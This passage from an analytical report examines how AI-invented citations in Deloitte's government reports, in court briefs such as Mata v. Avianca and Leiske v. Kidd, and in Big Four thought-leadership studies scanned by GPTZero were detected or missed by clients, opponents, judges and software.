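Language models often attribute invented titles to real researchers in the right field. These fake references look convincing to most people but absurd to the few who know the researcher's work. Rudge did not need a database to suspect the Burton Crawford book, because he knew roughly what she had written. Keyes and Tomblin Murphy could be more certain, because each knew she had not written the paper attributed to her.

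The journalists questioned the supposed authors, asked the people responsible about the errors and published the answers, which the specialists could not easily have done alone. In both the Australian and the American case, asking an author settled the matter more firmly than a failed search could have.

This kind of detection depends heavily on luck, because someone who knows the named researcher has to read that page of a long document and care enough to raise the matter. The Australian report also cited a non-existent paper by Björn Regnell, a Swedish software engineering professor whose publications Rudge, a welfare lawyer in Sydney, would have had no reason to know. If all the invented works had been attributed to researchers outside Rudge's field, he might well have missed them.

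How long the errors went unnoticed probably depended on how closely people read the documents. Errors in the American report, which was national news, were found after a week, while those in a provincial workforce plan took six months to find. Three cases are too few to establish this, and all of them involve documents that governments chose to publish. When a client keeps a report private, no outside specialist can read it and recognize a colleague's name.

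### Why the client did not see it

The Australian emails show the client checking footnotes three days before the final report was due. On 1 July 2025, an assistant director at the department sent Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues", which DEWR (2025) released with other correspondence. The list included broken links in 11 footnotes and missing and misplaced page numbers. The plan was for the department to send any other edits by the end of 2 July, and for Deloitte to fix the formatting and remove the word "draft" on 3 July and deliver the final report on 4 July.

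Her list goes from footnote 11 to footnote 41. In the final report, the non-existent Adams article is in footnote 14. It had no link, so anyone testing links would have skipped it. The fake Burton Crawford books had no links either, nor did any other scholarly work that the department later failed to find. The links that could break were to official web pages, which were mostly real. The invented books and articles looked complete without links.

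This was a check on presentation, which is largely what acceptance of a consultant's report involves. In a February 2025 progress report that DEWR also released, Deloitte tracked the project as a list of documents, each with a due date and a status. A client can easily see whether a document has arrived and covers the agreed topics, but it is harder to tell whether the footnotes are true, and the client has hired a specialist partly to avoid having to check.

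A lack of knowledge may keep some clients from checking a report, but it explains little in the department's case. After the newspaper's story, DEWR staff checked the citations in both documents one by one and marked 59 entries for review, 46 of them in the final report. Karp (2025), in *Deloitte's AI-tainted Employment Department Report Was Worse Than First Thought*, describes this as a "quick review" that the department undertook reluctantly. The staff mostly noted that they could not find a source, or that a committee, date or author was wrong, which did not require a law professor's expertise.

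DEWR was even better placed than Rudge to question some of the references. One was an overview of the compliance framework, supposedly published in 2018 by DEWR's predecessor in this policy area, the Department of Education, Skills and Employment, which was not created until 2020. DEWR's staff could not find the document. They also noticed that the report cited sections of the social security law that do not exist.

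Checking a small random sample of references is a good way to detect a badly contaminated list, but a poor way to find a few isolated fakes. Staff recorded that they could not find the source in about 20 of the roughly 140 entries for the final report. Someone who checked ten random entries before accepting the work would have had about an 80% chance of picking at least one of these. The chance would have been 64% for the South African draft, which had 6 fakes among 67 sources, but only about 13% for the American report, which had 7 among more than 500.

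The department's later check also missed problems. Staff approved citations that placed the same Terry Carney article in two different journals, one in each document, and at least one of those citations was probably wrong. They also approved a web address followed by several repeats of the department's own site name, each after a plus sign and a number. Text copied from ChatGPT's search answers often contains fragments like this. A reviewer who recognized the pattern would have had good reason to ask how Deloitte had compiled the references.

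A client that wants an independent report has another reason not to edit it closely. DEWR had commissioned Deloitte to assess one of the department's own systems, so detailed edits from its officials could have looked like interference. When Deloitte asked a DEWR official to approve its statement to the press, the official declined, saying that the statement rested on the firm's own assurance processes. Protecting a report's independence is a good reason to leave its conclusions alone, but it doesn't prevent a client from looking up the books the report cites.

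A failed report also embarrasses the client. In her September letter, Rishniw warned Deloitte of the reputational risk to both of them. That risk can't explain why the department missed the fakes, because it should make a client check more carefully before publishing. It better explains how the department described the September revision afterwards. An earlier version of the department's web page called the revision "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", though its own staff had marked 59 entries for review.

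Even so, the department demanded money back from Deloitte, insisted on a full check and corrected Deloitte's account to the Department of Finance. Finance, which manages the government-wide arrangements for hiring consultants, learned of the errors from the press, according to *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a statement by the Australian Greens, whose senators questioned officials about the case.

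### What happened to the false references

Deloitte and DEWR maintained that the errors did not affect the report's findings or recommendations, but Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations any longer. Part of the disagreement is about whether there were real sources behind the fake references. If a tool had garbled the titles of works that Deloitte's consultants had read, correcting the titles would restore the original evidence. Otherwise, the corrections would add evidence that played no part in the work.

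Deloitte's letter of 22 August paired each reference in the newspaper's enquiry with a replacement, which makes it possible to compare them.

| Reference in the July report | Deloitte's replacement | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Carney, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State" (2024) | Carney, "Automation and conditionality" (2024) | Author, journal, year, volume and issue |
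| Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* (2021), in six footnotes | A chapter by Burton Crawford and two co-authors in *The Automated State* (2021) | One author, publisher and year |
| Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion* (2021) | *Interpreting Executive Power* (2020), a book she co-edited | One name and publisher |
| Adams, "Choice, Responsibility and the Regulation of Behaviour" (2012) | Adams, "One office, three champions?" (2014), plus an article by two other scholars | Author |

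The Carney reference fits Deloitte's explanation well. The title was wrong, but the other details needed to find the article were right. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, Claude similarly gave the wrong title for a real article. The *Automated State* chapter might fit too, since a model asked to complete a reference to Burton Crawford's 2021 work could have turned the chapter into a book. But the six footnotes cited pages between 45 and 125, a much wider range than one chapter would normally cover, and the replacement gives no page numbers.

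The Adams reference is very hard to explain as a formatting error. The original title is about social security and individual responsibility. The replacement is about the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office, and it appeared in a different journal two years later. Deloitte introduced it with "Cf", which marks a source for comparison rather than direct support.

Janina Boughey, a law professor who co-wrote or co-edited some of the replacements, told the Australian Financial Review that these works did not support one of the report's statements and might support two others only in a general way. She did not think the statements came from a reading of her work. Burton Crawford agreed, and was not convinced that the first version had merely cited the wrong publications. Both had an interest in how others used their names, but they also knew the works well.

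HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* quotes Rudge as saying that where there had been one fake reference, the October version had "five, six or seven or eight" others. He took this as a sign that the original claims weren't based on any particular evidence. A long list could also mean that Deloitte had found plenty of support for a sound claim. A reader could tell by checking whether any one of the new sources supports the claim by itself.

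### Whether the findings survive

Adding a real source later can repair part of the damage. Readers can then check the claim, and if the source supports it, the claim is as well supported as if the source had been cited from the start.

A replacement citation can't show that the writer consulted any evidence before reaching the conclusion. It also tends to be one-sided, because someone looking for a source to support a finished sentence will search for works that agree with it and stop at the first good one. A writer who reads the research first may find that specialists disagree, and write a different sentence. Replacing only the footnote leaves in place any mistake that proper reading would have prevented.

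Deloitte's position is fairly strong on defects in the welfare software. Its conclusions about them came mainly from the code, interviews and the department's own documents, none of which the fake books affected. Both versions of the report described poor documentation and system defects that had gone undetected. A separate investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, a watchdog for federal agencies, found that the system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of more than 1,000 people. The Greens demanded that Deloitte repay its whole fee, but they also relied on the report's findings to argue that the government should stop suspending payments.

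It is weaker on the recommendations for a new system, some of which cited academic research. One proposed an overall strategy for developing the software and cited Carney's article. The journalist objected that Carney argues against excessive and restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte called the supposed conflict misguided and replied that a modular system, whose parts can be changed individually, would allow more human judgement in complex cases. That advice may be good, but it is Deloitte's own reasoning about software design, and a reader who saw Carney's name in the footnote would have expected his research to support it.

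After the October disclosure, Rudge raised a broader objection, telling Tadros and Karp that "the core analysis was done by an AI" and that Deloitte had failed to disclose it. He was right that the public had not been told, though the department had known and agreed. Using AI to analyse code does not make the analysis wrong, and the fake citations came from other tasks.

Still, the citations affect how much an outsider should trust the rest. The public can't inspect the department's code or Deloitte's interview records, but anyone can look up a book. If the part people can check is unreliable, they have some reason to doubt the part they can't, especially if the same team produced both. Deloitte added to this doubt in its letter to Finance, where it described the review of the code-analysis and citation outputs together and said that the review did not identify every error.

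The assurance that nothing important had changed came largely from Deloitte. In September, Rishniw wrote that the errors risked undermining "the substance and credibility" of the analysis and recommendations. A month later, her department said publicly that the substance remained intact. Between the two statements, Deloitte had completed what it called an independent review, directed by its own chief risk officer. On 27 October, the Department of Finance asked the firm how independent the investigators were from the project team.

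In the Newfoundland and Labrador report, correcting the footnotes does less to settle whether the recommendations still hold. The Independent found that Deloitte had used made-up papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses, which compare what a measure costs with what it achieves. If a fake study supplied a figure, a real study may give a different one, and Deloitte would have to redo the calculation to find out whether the recommendation changes.

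## How opposing lawyers and judges find false citations

A lawyer's brief goes to an opponent who gains by finding faults in it, whereas the governments that hired Deloitte had no reason to hope its reports were wrong. The opposing lawyer has to read the brief to answer it, and can look up every case it cites. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* adds that reading the other side's cases is useful even when all of them are real, because some turn out to be weaker than the brief suggests. A judge then reads the same brief before ruling. No other commissioned expert work gets such regular outside checking, although opponents and judges both miss many errors.

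### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known example began with an injury claim against the airline Avianca. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their response. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that they said their limited research subscription made federal decisions hard to find. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with quotations. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which they attributed to a federal appeals court.

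Avianca's lawyers had to respond to these cases but could not find them, and told the court. The claimant's lawyers stood by the citations instead of withdrawing them, and submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they cited more cases that did not exist.

In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith and gave much weight to their conduct after the warning.

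Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling, watermarked to warn readers against citing it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis both added the opinion's full text to their databases along with the ruling, and linked the fake opinion's citations. The publishers replaced the text with an image within a few days. They now attach warnings to rulings that discuss fake cases, but both have occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation, so a lookup can be unreliable.

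### Leiske v. Kidd: real cases, invented law

Searching for the cases was enough to expose the fakes in *Mata*, but it would have exposed only part of the problem in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later the defendants' lawyers told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations, and he filed a corrected version.

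The corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the sentences. For example, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that it still cited a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the idea that the financial interests of people who run a company almost always match the company's own. That idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which is about somebody using corporate funds for personal benefit.

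Deleting the quotation marks made the errors harder to find. Before, anyone could search the decision for the quoted words and see that they were missing. Now each sentence was a paraphrase of a real case with a correct citation, and only someone who read the decision could tell that it was wrong. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the misquotations had become misrepresented holdings.

The defendants' lawyers had read the decisions. They sent the court a list of the remaining misrepresentations and pointed out similar problems in the plaintiffs' summary judgment papers. Rollo complained that they should have raised the errors with him first, insisted that the cases supported his arguments, and accused them of seeking a "litigation advantage". They probably were seeking one, and opponents read so closely in large part for that reason. Will answered that there is "nothing to negotiate or compromise"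 when a lawyer gives a court false citations.

The advantage was small. Will had already rejected the defendants' objections on the fees in February, so the side that cited invented law won on that issue. In November she fined Rollo $2,500 but did not penalize his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

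Other briefs also mix invented cases with real ones that are misquoted or don't support the argument. Sterne Kessler's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings and Orders* describes *Tercero v. Sacramento Logistics*, in which a federal court in California found that a lawyer had cited two cases that did not exist, ten that did not contain the words she quoted, and twelve that did not support her points. Checking only whether each case existed would have caught just the first two. At an Ontario hearing described in Slaw's *Beyond Fake Cases*, a lawyer could not find a quotation in the real decision that the other side had cited for it. The judge called a recess so that the other side could look for the passage.

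### Opponents who noticed nothing

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025, the opposing lawyers missed far more obvious errors. The appellant's lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his briefs. WisBlawg (2025), a University of Wisconsin law blog, reports that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated and that some of the cases did not exist. The court discovered this itself and said the opposing lawyers seemed to have learned of the problem only when it ordered the appellant's lawyer to explain himself. The court fined him $10,000 but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications.

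Someone who looked up two of the 23 quotations at random would have had a better than 99% chance of finding at least one fabrication, so the opposing lawyers probably looked up none of them.

A similar case, *Landberg v. City of New York*, came before a New York appeals court in 2026. A woman who had tripped on a loose brick had sued the landowner and the city. While preparing for the hearing, the judges noticed that her lawyer's brief cited at least three cases that appeared to be fictitious and misrepresented ten others. Neither defendant had pointed this out. The city's lawyer said she had read the brief but concentrated on the part about the city. According to UIC Law Library, one of the judges told the landowner's lawyer that anyone who had read the brief and looked at the cases would have realized something was wrong.

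The federal appeals court in Chicago has at least twice raised opposing counsel's failure to catch false citations. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, about half of the cases cited in an immigration brief either did not exist or came from a different court than the brief claimed, and the judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a lawyer had copied citations from an earlier brief without checking them. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) reports that the court criticized him and then, more gently, opposing counsel. Such copying can spread a fake citation to other documents if nobody catches it.

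Opposing lawyers can miss fake citations because their job is to win, and checking citations is only one way to do that. In both *Noland* and *Landberg*, the side that missed the fakes won anyway. The *Noland* court called the appeal frivolous, and the *Landberg* court upheld the earlier ruling in the defendants' favour. A lawyer with a strong case can often rely on her own authorities and spare her client the cost of reading the other side's. If that is common, fakes in weak briefs are especially likely to get past the opponent. This is a guess from two cases, though, and in *Leiske* the defendants read closely and lost.

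Old habits probably matter too. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal in *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* that lawyers may once have double-checked an opponent's citation only if it looked questionable or supported something unusual. This was a sensible way to find human errors, but it works badly against AI fakes like those in *Lacey*, which looked sound.

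Sometimes lawyers on both sides file false citations. In June 2026 Sharion Aycock, a federal judge in Mississippi, sanctioned lawyers on both sides of a civil case for AI-assisted briefs that cited non-existent cases. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* reports that four lawyers had to pay $8,000 in total. If both sides draft with AI and neither checks the cases cited, the judge is the first person to do so.

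### When nobody is there to object

Some court applications have no opposing lawyer to check the citations. In the English case *Cork v Smith*, Pinsent Masons applied for a block transfer, which moves a group of insolvency cases from one practitioner to another. Nelsons' *Cork v Smith* explains that judges usually decide such applications on paper, without a hearing or submissions, and so are particularly easy to mislead. The law firm Conyers describes how the judge in what appears to be the same case found the error. He read about a procedure for liquidators that he had never heard of, looked up the legislation and saw that it was nothing like the text in the applying firm's letter. He was suspicious because he knew the field, as Rudge was with the Burton Crawford book, and a judge who seldom handled insolvency might have missed the error.

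In other cases the opponent is a person without a lawyer. Liu and colleagues write that these litigants have no access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. They discuss this mainly as a reason why people without lawyers file fakes, but it also makes it hard for these people to check what a lawyer files against them. A Canadian without a lawyer can reasonably check whether a case exists, because the free database CanLII holds most of the country's court opinions. Checking is harder in the United States, where the free archives are less complete.

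This imbalance may distort Charlotin's database, where most of the American cases involve people who represented themselves. When one of them sues a company, the company's lawyers can check the filing's citations in Westlaw. When a lawyer files a false citation against somebody without a lawyer, the judge may be the only one able to spot it. Self-represented litigants may well file more false citations than lawyers do, but some of the difference could arise because opposing lawyers are more likely to check their filings.

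### False citations in judges' own rulings

If neither the opposing lawyer nor the judge notices a false citation, it can end up in a court order. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia case between a husband and wife, the trial court's judgment included fictitious cases from the husband's lawyer, who then repeated them in his appeal brief. Barry Nilsson's *AI hallucinations in court* reports that the Georgia Court of Appeals overturned the judgment and ordered the lawyer to pay costs.

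In a California dispute over visits to a dog, fake citations ended up in a court order without anyone at the court using AI. Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter refusing to share the dog with her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos. His lawyer answered the letter without noticing that the cases were fake. She later cited them in a proposed order, which lawyers in American courts often draft for the judge, and the judge adopted it.

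Torres then appealed, arguing that the judge had relied on fake cases. The appeals court agreed that this was an error but held in March 2026 that he had lost the right to complain, because his own lawyer had presented the cases to the judge. The ABA Journal quotes the court as saying that overlooking this would "effectively excuse" the lawyer's failure to verify the cases.

Judges' offices have also produced errors, and in 2025 two federal judges withdrew faulty rulings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, publicly criticized both. The losing side has a motive to read a ruling closely, since it will be looking for grounds to appeal, but most people would not think to check whether the cases a judge cites exist.

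### Whose job is it?

Many judges say that neither they nor the opposing lawyers should have to check a filer's citations. Liu and colleagues cite decisions in which several federal and state courts said that opponents, law clerks and judges are badly placed to verify what a filer did not. This is partly because a fake case takes longer to check than a real one. A single search will confirm a real case, but a clerk may have to search for a fake one by name and by citation in more than one database to be sure it does not exist. A London tribunal called this a "fool's errand", according to *Judge Rebukes Solicitors For Using AI To Cite Fake Cases* (Lennox, 2026).

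Judges who check for false citations have less time for other cases. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, wrote that her court, one of the busiest in the country, had "scant resources to spare" for finding AI citations. In New York, the magistrate judge Lee Dunst found that five cases cited in a motion did not exist, and had to research the law on lawyers' misuse of AI when he should have been settling a routine point of procedure. Opponents lose time as well. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Canadian Cases Involving Improper Use of AI in Court Proceedings* (2026) quotes the judge in *Zhang v. Chen*, who recognized that two invented cases cited by a lawyer had forced the other side to take extra steps.

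Yet judges increasingly blame opponents for not checking. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up his opponent's non-existent cases. It said lawyers must do a basic check of the cases the other side cites, and that a court should not be "the last line of defense". In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, a Texas court told all parties it expected them to report such errors. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* argues that *Noland*, read together with California's ethics rules, implies a duty to catch and report an opponent's fake citations.

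That goes further than the rules as written. UIC Law Library notes that lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about but have no duty to look for it. Wilkinson calls it a "slippery slope" to punish lawyers whose own filings are accurate. April Dawson, a law professor who tracks these rulings, replies that a lawyer who answers every argument properly will discover along the way that cited cases are missing.

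Dawson is right about missing cases. The two positions can be reconciled if the filer has to check everything and the opponent only has to open the cases she needs to answer. The filer chose the sources and can check them before anyone relies on them, whereas the opponent has little time and a client who did nothing wrong but pays for her hours. But a basic check would not have found the invented law in the corrected *Leiske* brief. Courts that want opponents to catch such errors are asking them to read every decision in full, which costs their clients much more.

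### How often opponents find the errors, and how often judges do

No public dataset seems to show whether opposing lawyers or judges find more false citations. *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), from the Australian Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, sorts 520 cases from ten countries by type of AI user, country, court and year. Charlotin's database has columns for the AI tool and the penalty but none for who found the false citation. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviews 100 recent American cases involving lawyers but focuses on the lawyers' behavior after the discovery. Thomson Reuters found 22 cases within about a month in which "courts or opposing parties" had spotted fake cases, but did not count the two groups separately. Bloomberg Government says only that opponents often point out fakes and that judges sometimes discover them.

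A rough tally is possible for 20 cases in which a published account states or clearly implies who noticed first.

| Who noticed first | Cases |
|---|---|
| The opponent (8) | *Mata*; *Leiske*; *Tercero*; the Ontario motion; Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion; Gordon Rees's filings for Jackson Hospital; *Valu v Minister for Immigration* (Australia); an Illinois case in which a firm and its partner had to pay the other side's law firm $59,500 |
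| The court (11) | *Noland*; *Landberg*; *Perez-Castillo*; *Dec*; *Nuvola*; *Elizondo*; *Lacey*; *Cork v Smith*; Dunst's case in New York; *Director of Public Prosecutions v GR* (Australia); the Delaware brief that reached local counsel at the last minute |
| The lawyer who filed it (1) | A case in Delaware's federal court |

This is a convenience sample, so it can't show whether opposing lawyers or judges find more false citations. The first six cases in the court's row are well known because the judges complained about opponents who had missed the fakes. Without those six, opponents would lead by eight cases to five. The tally does show that each regularly finds errors the other has missed or not yet seen, so neither is a sufficient check alone.

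The public record may also overstate the courts' share of these discoveries. A judge who finds a fake citation can write about it in a ruling, while an opponent who finds one can tell the other side, which may correct the brief before anybody rules on it. The Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession says its search would miss errors that the parties resolve before a hearing. Lawyers who discover their own mistakes are probably the most under-counted. In the single example above, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction the lawyer, partly because he had disclosed the errors quickly. A lawyer who corrected a brief before anyone complained might never appear in a decision.

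Even the decisions that do discuss fake citations are hard to count. UNC Law Library reports that at the beginning of June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. Some of the gap exists because the three use different criteria.

### Do small firms make more errors, or get caught more?

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Stanford's Riana Pfefferkorn, is the best-known study of the lawyers in these cases. She searched Charlotin's database in October 2025 for American cases involving lawyers, then read the court orders and looked up the size of each firm. Her 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices, of which half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only 11 private firms were larger. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the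 defendant in 31%, and the rest were in areas such as bankruptcy and family law.

Pfefferkorn's explanation is that lawyers in small practices are overworked and short of support, so AI tools look like a godsend. The *Mata* lawyers' limited research subscription fits this account. But her sample includes only errors that an opponent or a court noticed, so a group of lawyers could be common in it because it files more briefs, puts fake citations in a larger share of them, or gets caught more often when it does.

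Among the caught cases in the sample, small and solo practices outnumber larger private firms by 116 to 11, or about 10.5 to 1. The number of caught cases in each group equals the number of flawed filings multiplied by the chance that someone outside notices and reports an error. If both groups had filed the same number of flawed briefs, outsiders would have to be more than ten times as likely to catch those from small and solo practices.

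A detection gap that large is hard to believe. Large firms tend to face well-funded opponents, who should be more likely to check their briefs. Large firms may also be better at getting an error corrected before a judge writes about it, which would lower their count, but probably not by a factor of ten. Small practices therefore very likely do file more of the flawed briefs. The data can't show whether a given brief from a small practice is more likely to contain a fake, because Pfefferkorn did not have figures for how many briefs each group files. If small practices file most of the briefs in American courts, they would dominate the sample even with an average error rate.

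The finding about plaintiffs is much weaker. Plaintiffs' cases outnumbered defendants' cases by only 1.8 to 1 (64 to 35), and a modest difference in detection could account for the whole gap. Defendants are often companies or insurers that pay their lawyers by the hour, so they can afford to have someone look up each case. A plaintiff's lawyer who works alone for a share of the winnings has less time to check a defendant's brief. If small practices mostly represent plaintiffs, the finding about plaintiffs may also add little to the one about small practices.

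The sample is also more than a year old and ends before Sullivan & Cromwell's letter and the *Leiske* brief. A few prominent cases do not change the overall proportions, but they show that large firms are not immune. A proper comparison of error rates would require drawing briefs at random from firms of every size and checking all the citations, including those to which no opponent or judge objected.

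## Software scans of published reports, and the errors nobody finds

In 2026 GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI text and checking citations, reported false or garbled sources in studies from EY, KPMG, PwC and Accenture. These were "thought leadership" studies, which consultancies publish to advertise their expertise. No client orders such studies, and no opposing lawyer checks them. They are not commissioned expert work in the strict sense, but the same firms write them under their own names.

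### GPTZero's scans of consultancy reports

GPTZero outlines its method in *Chasing the Hallucinations*, the series in which it publishes its findings. An automated pipeline looks for public reports from the major consultancies and runs them through a tool called Hallucination Check, which searches for each cited source. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which reuses the company's data on academic papers, the tool searches the web and scholarly databases and tests whether links and identifiers work. It flags any citation it can't verify, and a staff member then checks those by hand. The manual check matters because many real sources, such as deleted press releases, are no longer online.

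EY Canada was the first firm in the series, in May 2026. Its 44-page *Points of Attack*, published in late 2025, is about fraud against loyalty schemes such as airline miles. GPTZero judged 16 of its 27 references to be hallucinated, which Development Corporate's *AI Hallucinations in Consulting Reports Are Now an Enterprise Due Diligence Crisis* puts at about 60%. Some of the real evidence was also poorly cited. EY attributed the statistic that 72% of loyalty programmes had reported theft or fraud to a payments company on page 6 and to a fraud-prevention company on page 11. The statistic seems to come from a 2017 survey that neither company conducted.

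In June GPTZero checked KPMG's *Total Experience*, an October 2025 study of how companies serve customers with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). It found that only 5 of the 45 citations accurately pointed to a real source. Some of the study's examples were also wrong. KPMG described Sara, an assistant at the airline Emirates, as a chatbot that can change passengers' flights, but Sara is a robot and can't change flights.

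PwC Middle East followed in July with four reports. In one, PwC wrote that the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using Citizen Pulse, its system for analysing feedback from citizens. GPTZero found nothing in the cited pages to support this and almost no public trace of the system, although PwC Australia had once run surveys under the same name. Another report put the number of public charging points for electric cars in China at 13 million. The cited source gives 3.58 million, and GPTZero suspects PwC confused charging points with electric cars sold.

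GPTZero also found the errors in the Accenture case, which the Financial Times reported in early November. According to Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026), GPTZero flagged 15 of 89 citations in a paper on agricultural policy that Accenture's African arm had produced with IE University in Spain. It also flagged 7 of 102 and 9 of 54 in two unofficial research papers that Accenture employees had posted online.

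### No client and no opponent

The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes the reports as designed to drum up consulting work. PwC could publish such a report without anyone having to accept it first, and nobody would lose a lawsuit if it was wrong. Readers who skim it for ideas have little reason to open the footnotes.

The organizations described in the KPMG report could easily have exposed it. The report described AI projects at the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, the Swiss railways and Transport for London, and all four disputed the claims, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. They knew their own operations as well as Katherine Keyes knew her own publications. But the report had been public for about eight months when GPTZero's findings came out. An organization may not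 complain about a false case study that flatters it, even if somebody there reads it.

It is unclear how well these studies apply to paid work. A firm has more reason to check a report when the client can refuse to pay, and it may give marketing reports to more junior staff. But most paid reports stay private, so scanning companies can't test them. Deloitte's two government reports show that paid work can have the same faults, but not how often it does.

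### Is a paraphrased title a hallucination?

Of the 40 citations outside the KPMG figure of 5 in 45, GPTZero counted 16 as hallucinations and 12 as "unsure", and found 12 too vague to match with anything. It doesn't claim that all 40 sources are nonexistent, though the figure may give that impression. For each of the 16 hallucinations, its table names a real page as the likely source.

Most of the 16 have a paraphrased title and the wrong author. KPMG, for example, cited "AI Integration: Transforming Financial Journeys" and named the bank BNP Paribas as the author. GPTZero matched this to "BNP Paribas Accelerates AI Integration: What This Means in Practice", an article on another organization's website. The citation is bad, but its source is not fabricated the way *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* was. GPTZero's verdicts are also somewhat inconsistent. It recorded a wrong title and a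 wrong author for both a Philips citation and a National Health Service citation, but marked the first as a hallucination and the second as unsure.

GPTZero defends the broad definition by arguing that language models produce such errors and people rarely do. A person might mistype a title but would not reword nearly every title in a list. This is a reasonable argument that KPMG used an AI tool, but it is weaker evidence of how badly the report misleads its readers. GPTZero tested that better by comparing 33 of the citations with the passages that rely on them, leaving out the 12 it could not identify. The following counts combine its two tables.

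| Verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Six of the 16 "hallucinated" citations led to a page that fully supported KPMG's claim, compared with one of the five that GPTZero had passed. The numbers are small, but they give no sign that garbled titles go with false claims. More seriously, 14 of the 33 identifiable sources did not support the text, and correcting the titles would not fix that.

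GPTZero's count for EY includes one reference, to an article on the technology site BleepingComputer, that it marked as hallucinated because the link was dead, though it noted that the article might have been removed. The definition GPTZero printed with its later investigations excludes dead links. GPTZero could have looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, as Rao and colleagues did. Other entries in EY's list are much clearer, such as a Gartner document whose title matches nothing Gartner has published.

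GPTZero was more cautious than the press in the PwC case. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) described four reports "stuffed with fake footnotes and made-up sources", but only four citations across all four reports were hallucinated by GPTZero's definition. Most of GPTZero's evidence against PwC consists of real sources that do not contain what PwC cited them for. Tech Times likewise put "31 fake citations" in its headline about Accenture, then warned in the article that GPTZero's definition includes real publications cited with wrong details and that 31 is not a count of non-existent studies.

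### GPTZero's interest, and what the Financial Times confirmed

GPTZero ends each of these investigations by inviting readers to try its checking tool. Promoting the tool gives it a reason to look for errors that nobody else is paid to find, and to count doubtful cases as errors. It also has a reason to be careful, because a false accusation against a large firm would damage the tool's reputation. It publishes its verdict on each citation, so readers can recount the totals.

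GPTZero's choice of reports is harder to check. In its investigations, the company names the reports that failed but not how many its pipeline scanned. Finding flawed reports from four firms would suggest a much more common problem if GPTZero had scanned ten reports than if it had scanned ten thousand. The company also writes that the PwC reports with suspicious citations tended to score high on its AI-text detector, but showing a correlation would require comparing them with reports whose citations were sound.

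The Financial Times supplied some independent evidence. It verified the errors in the KPMG and PwC reports. In the KPMG case, the replies from the four named organizations are stronger evidence than any search. One PwC footnote, for a survey of Middle Eastern chief executives, linked to a news article that never mentioned the survey. Tech Times reports that the newspaper also examined examples from Accenture's agriculture paper and found factual errors and claims that their sources did not support. Accounts of the newspaper's work mention particular examples, not a recount of GPTZero's totals. GPTZero had given the EY findings to another outlet, Sherwood News.

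The firms disputed the cause or scale of the errors more than their existence. EY and KPMG withdrew their reports, according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*. According to The Decoder, PwC told the Financial Times it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", but it did not explain how the errors got in. Accenture said its review found human error and no evidence of AI hallucinations in the agriculture paper, but would not say how it reached that conclusion.

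Accenture could be right, since a wrong title or year doesn't prove that AI was used, and ordinary reference software also makes mistakes. The cause matters to a firm deciding what to change, but it has little bearing on how to judge the firm's review, which missed the errors either way.

### An invented McKinsey report

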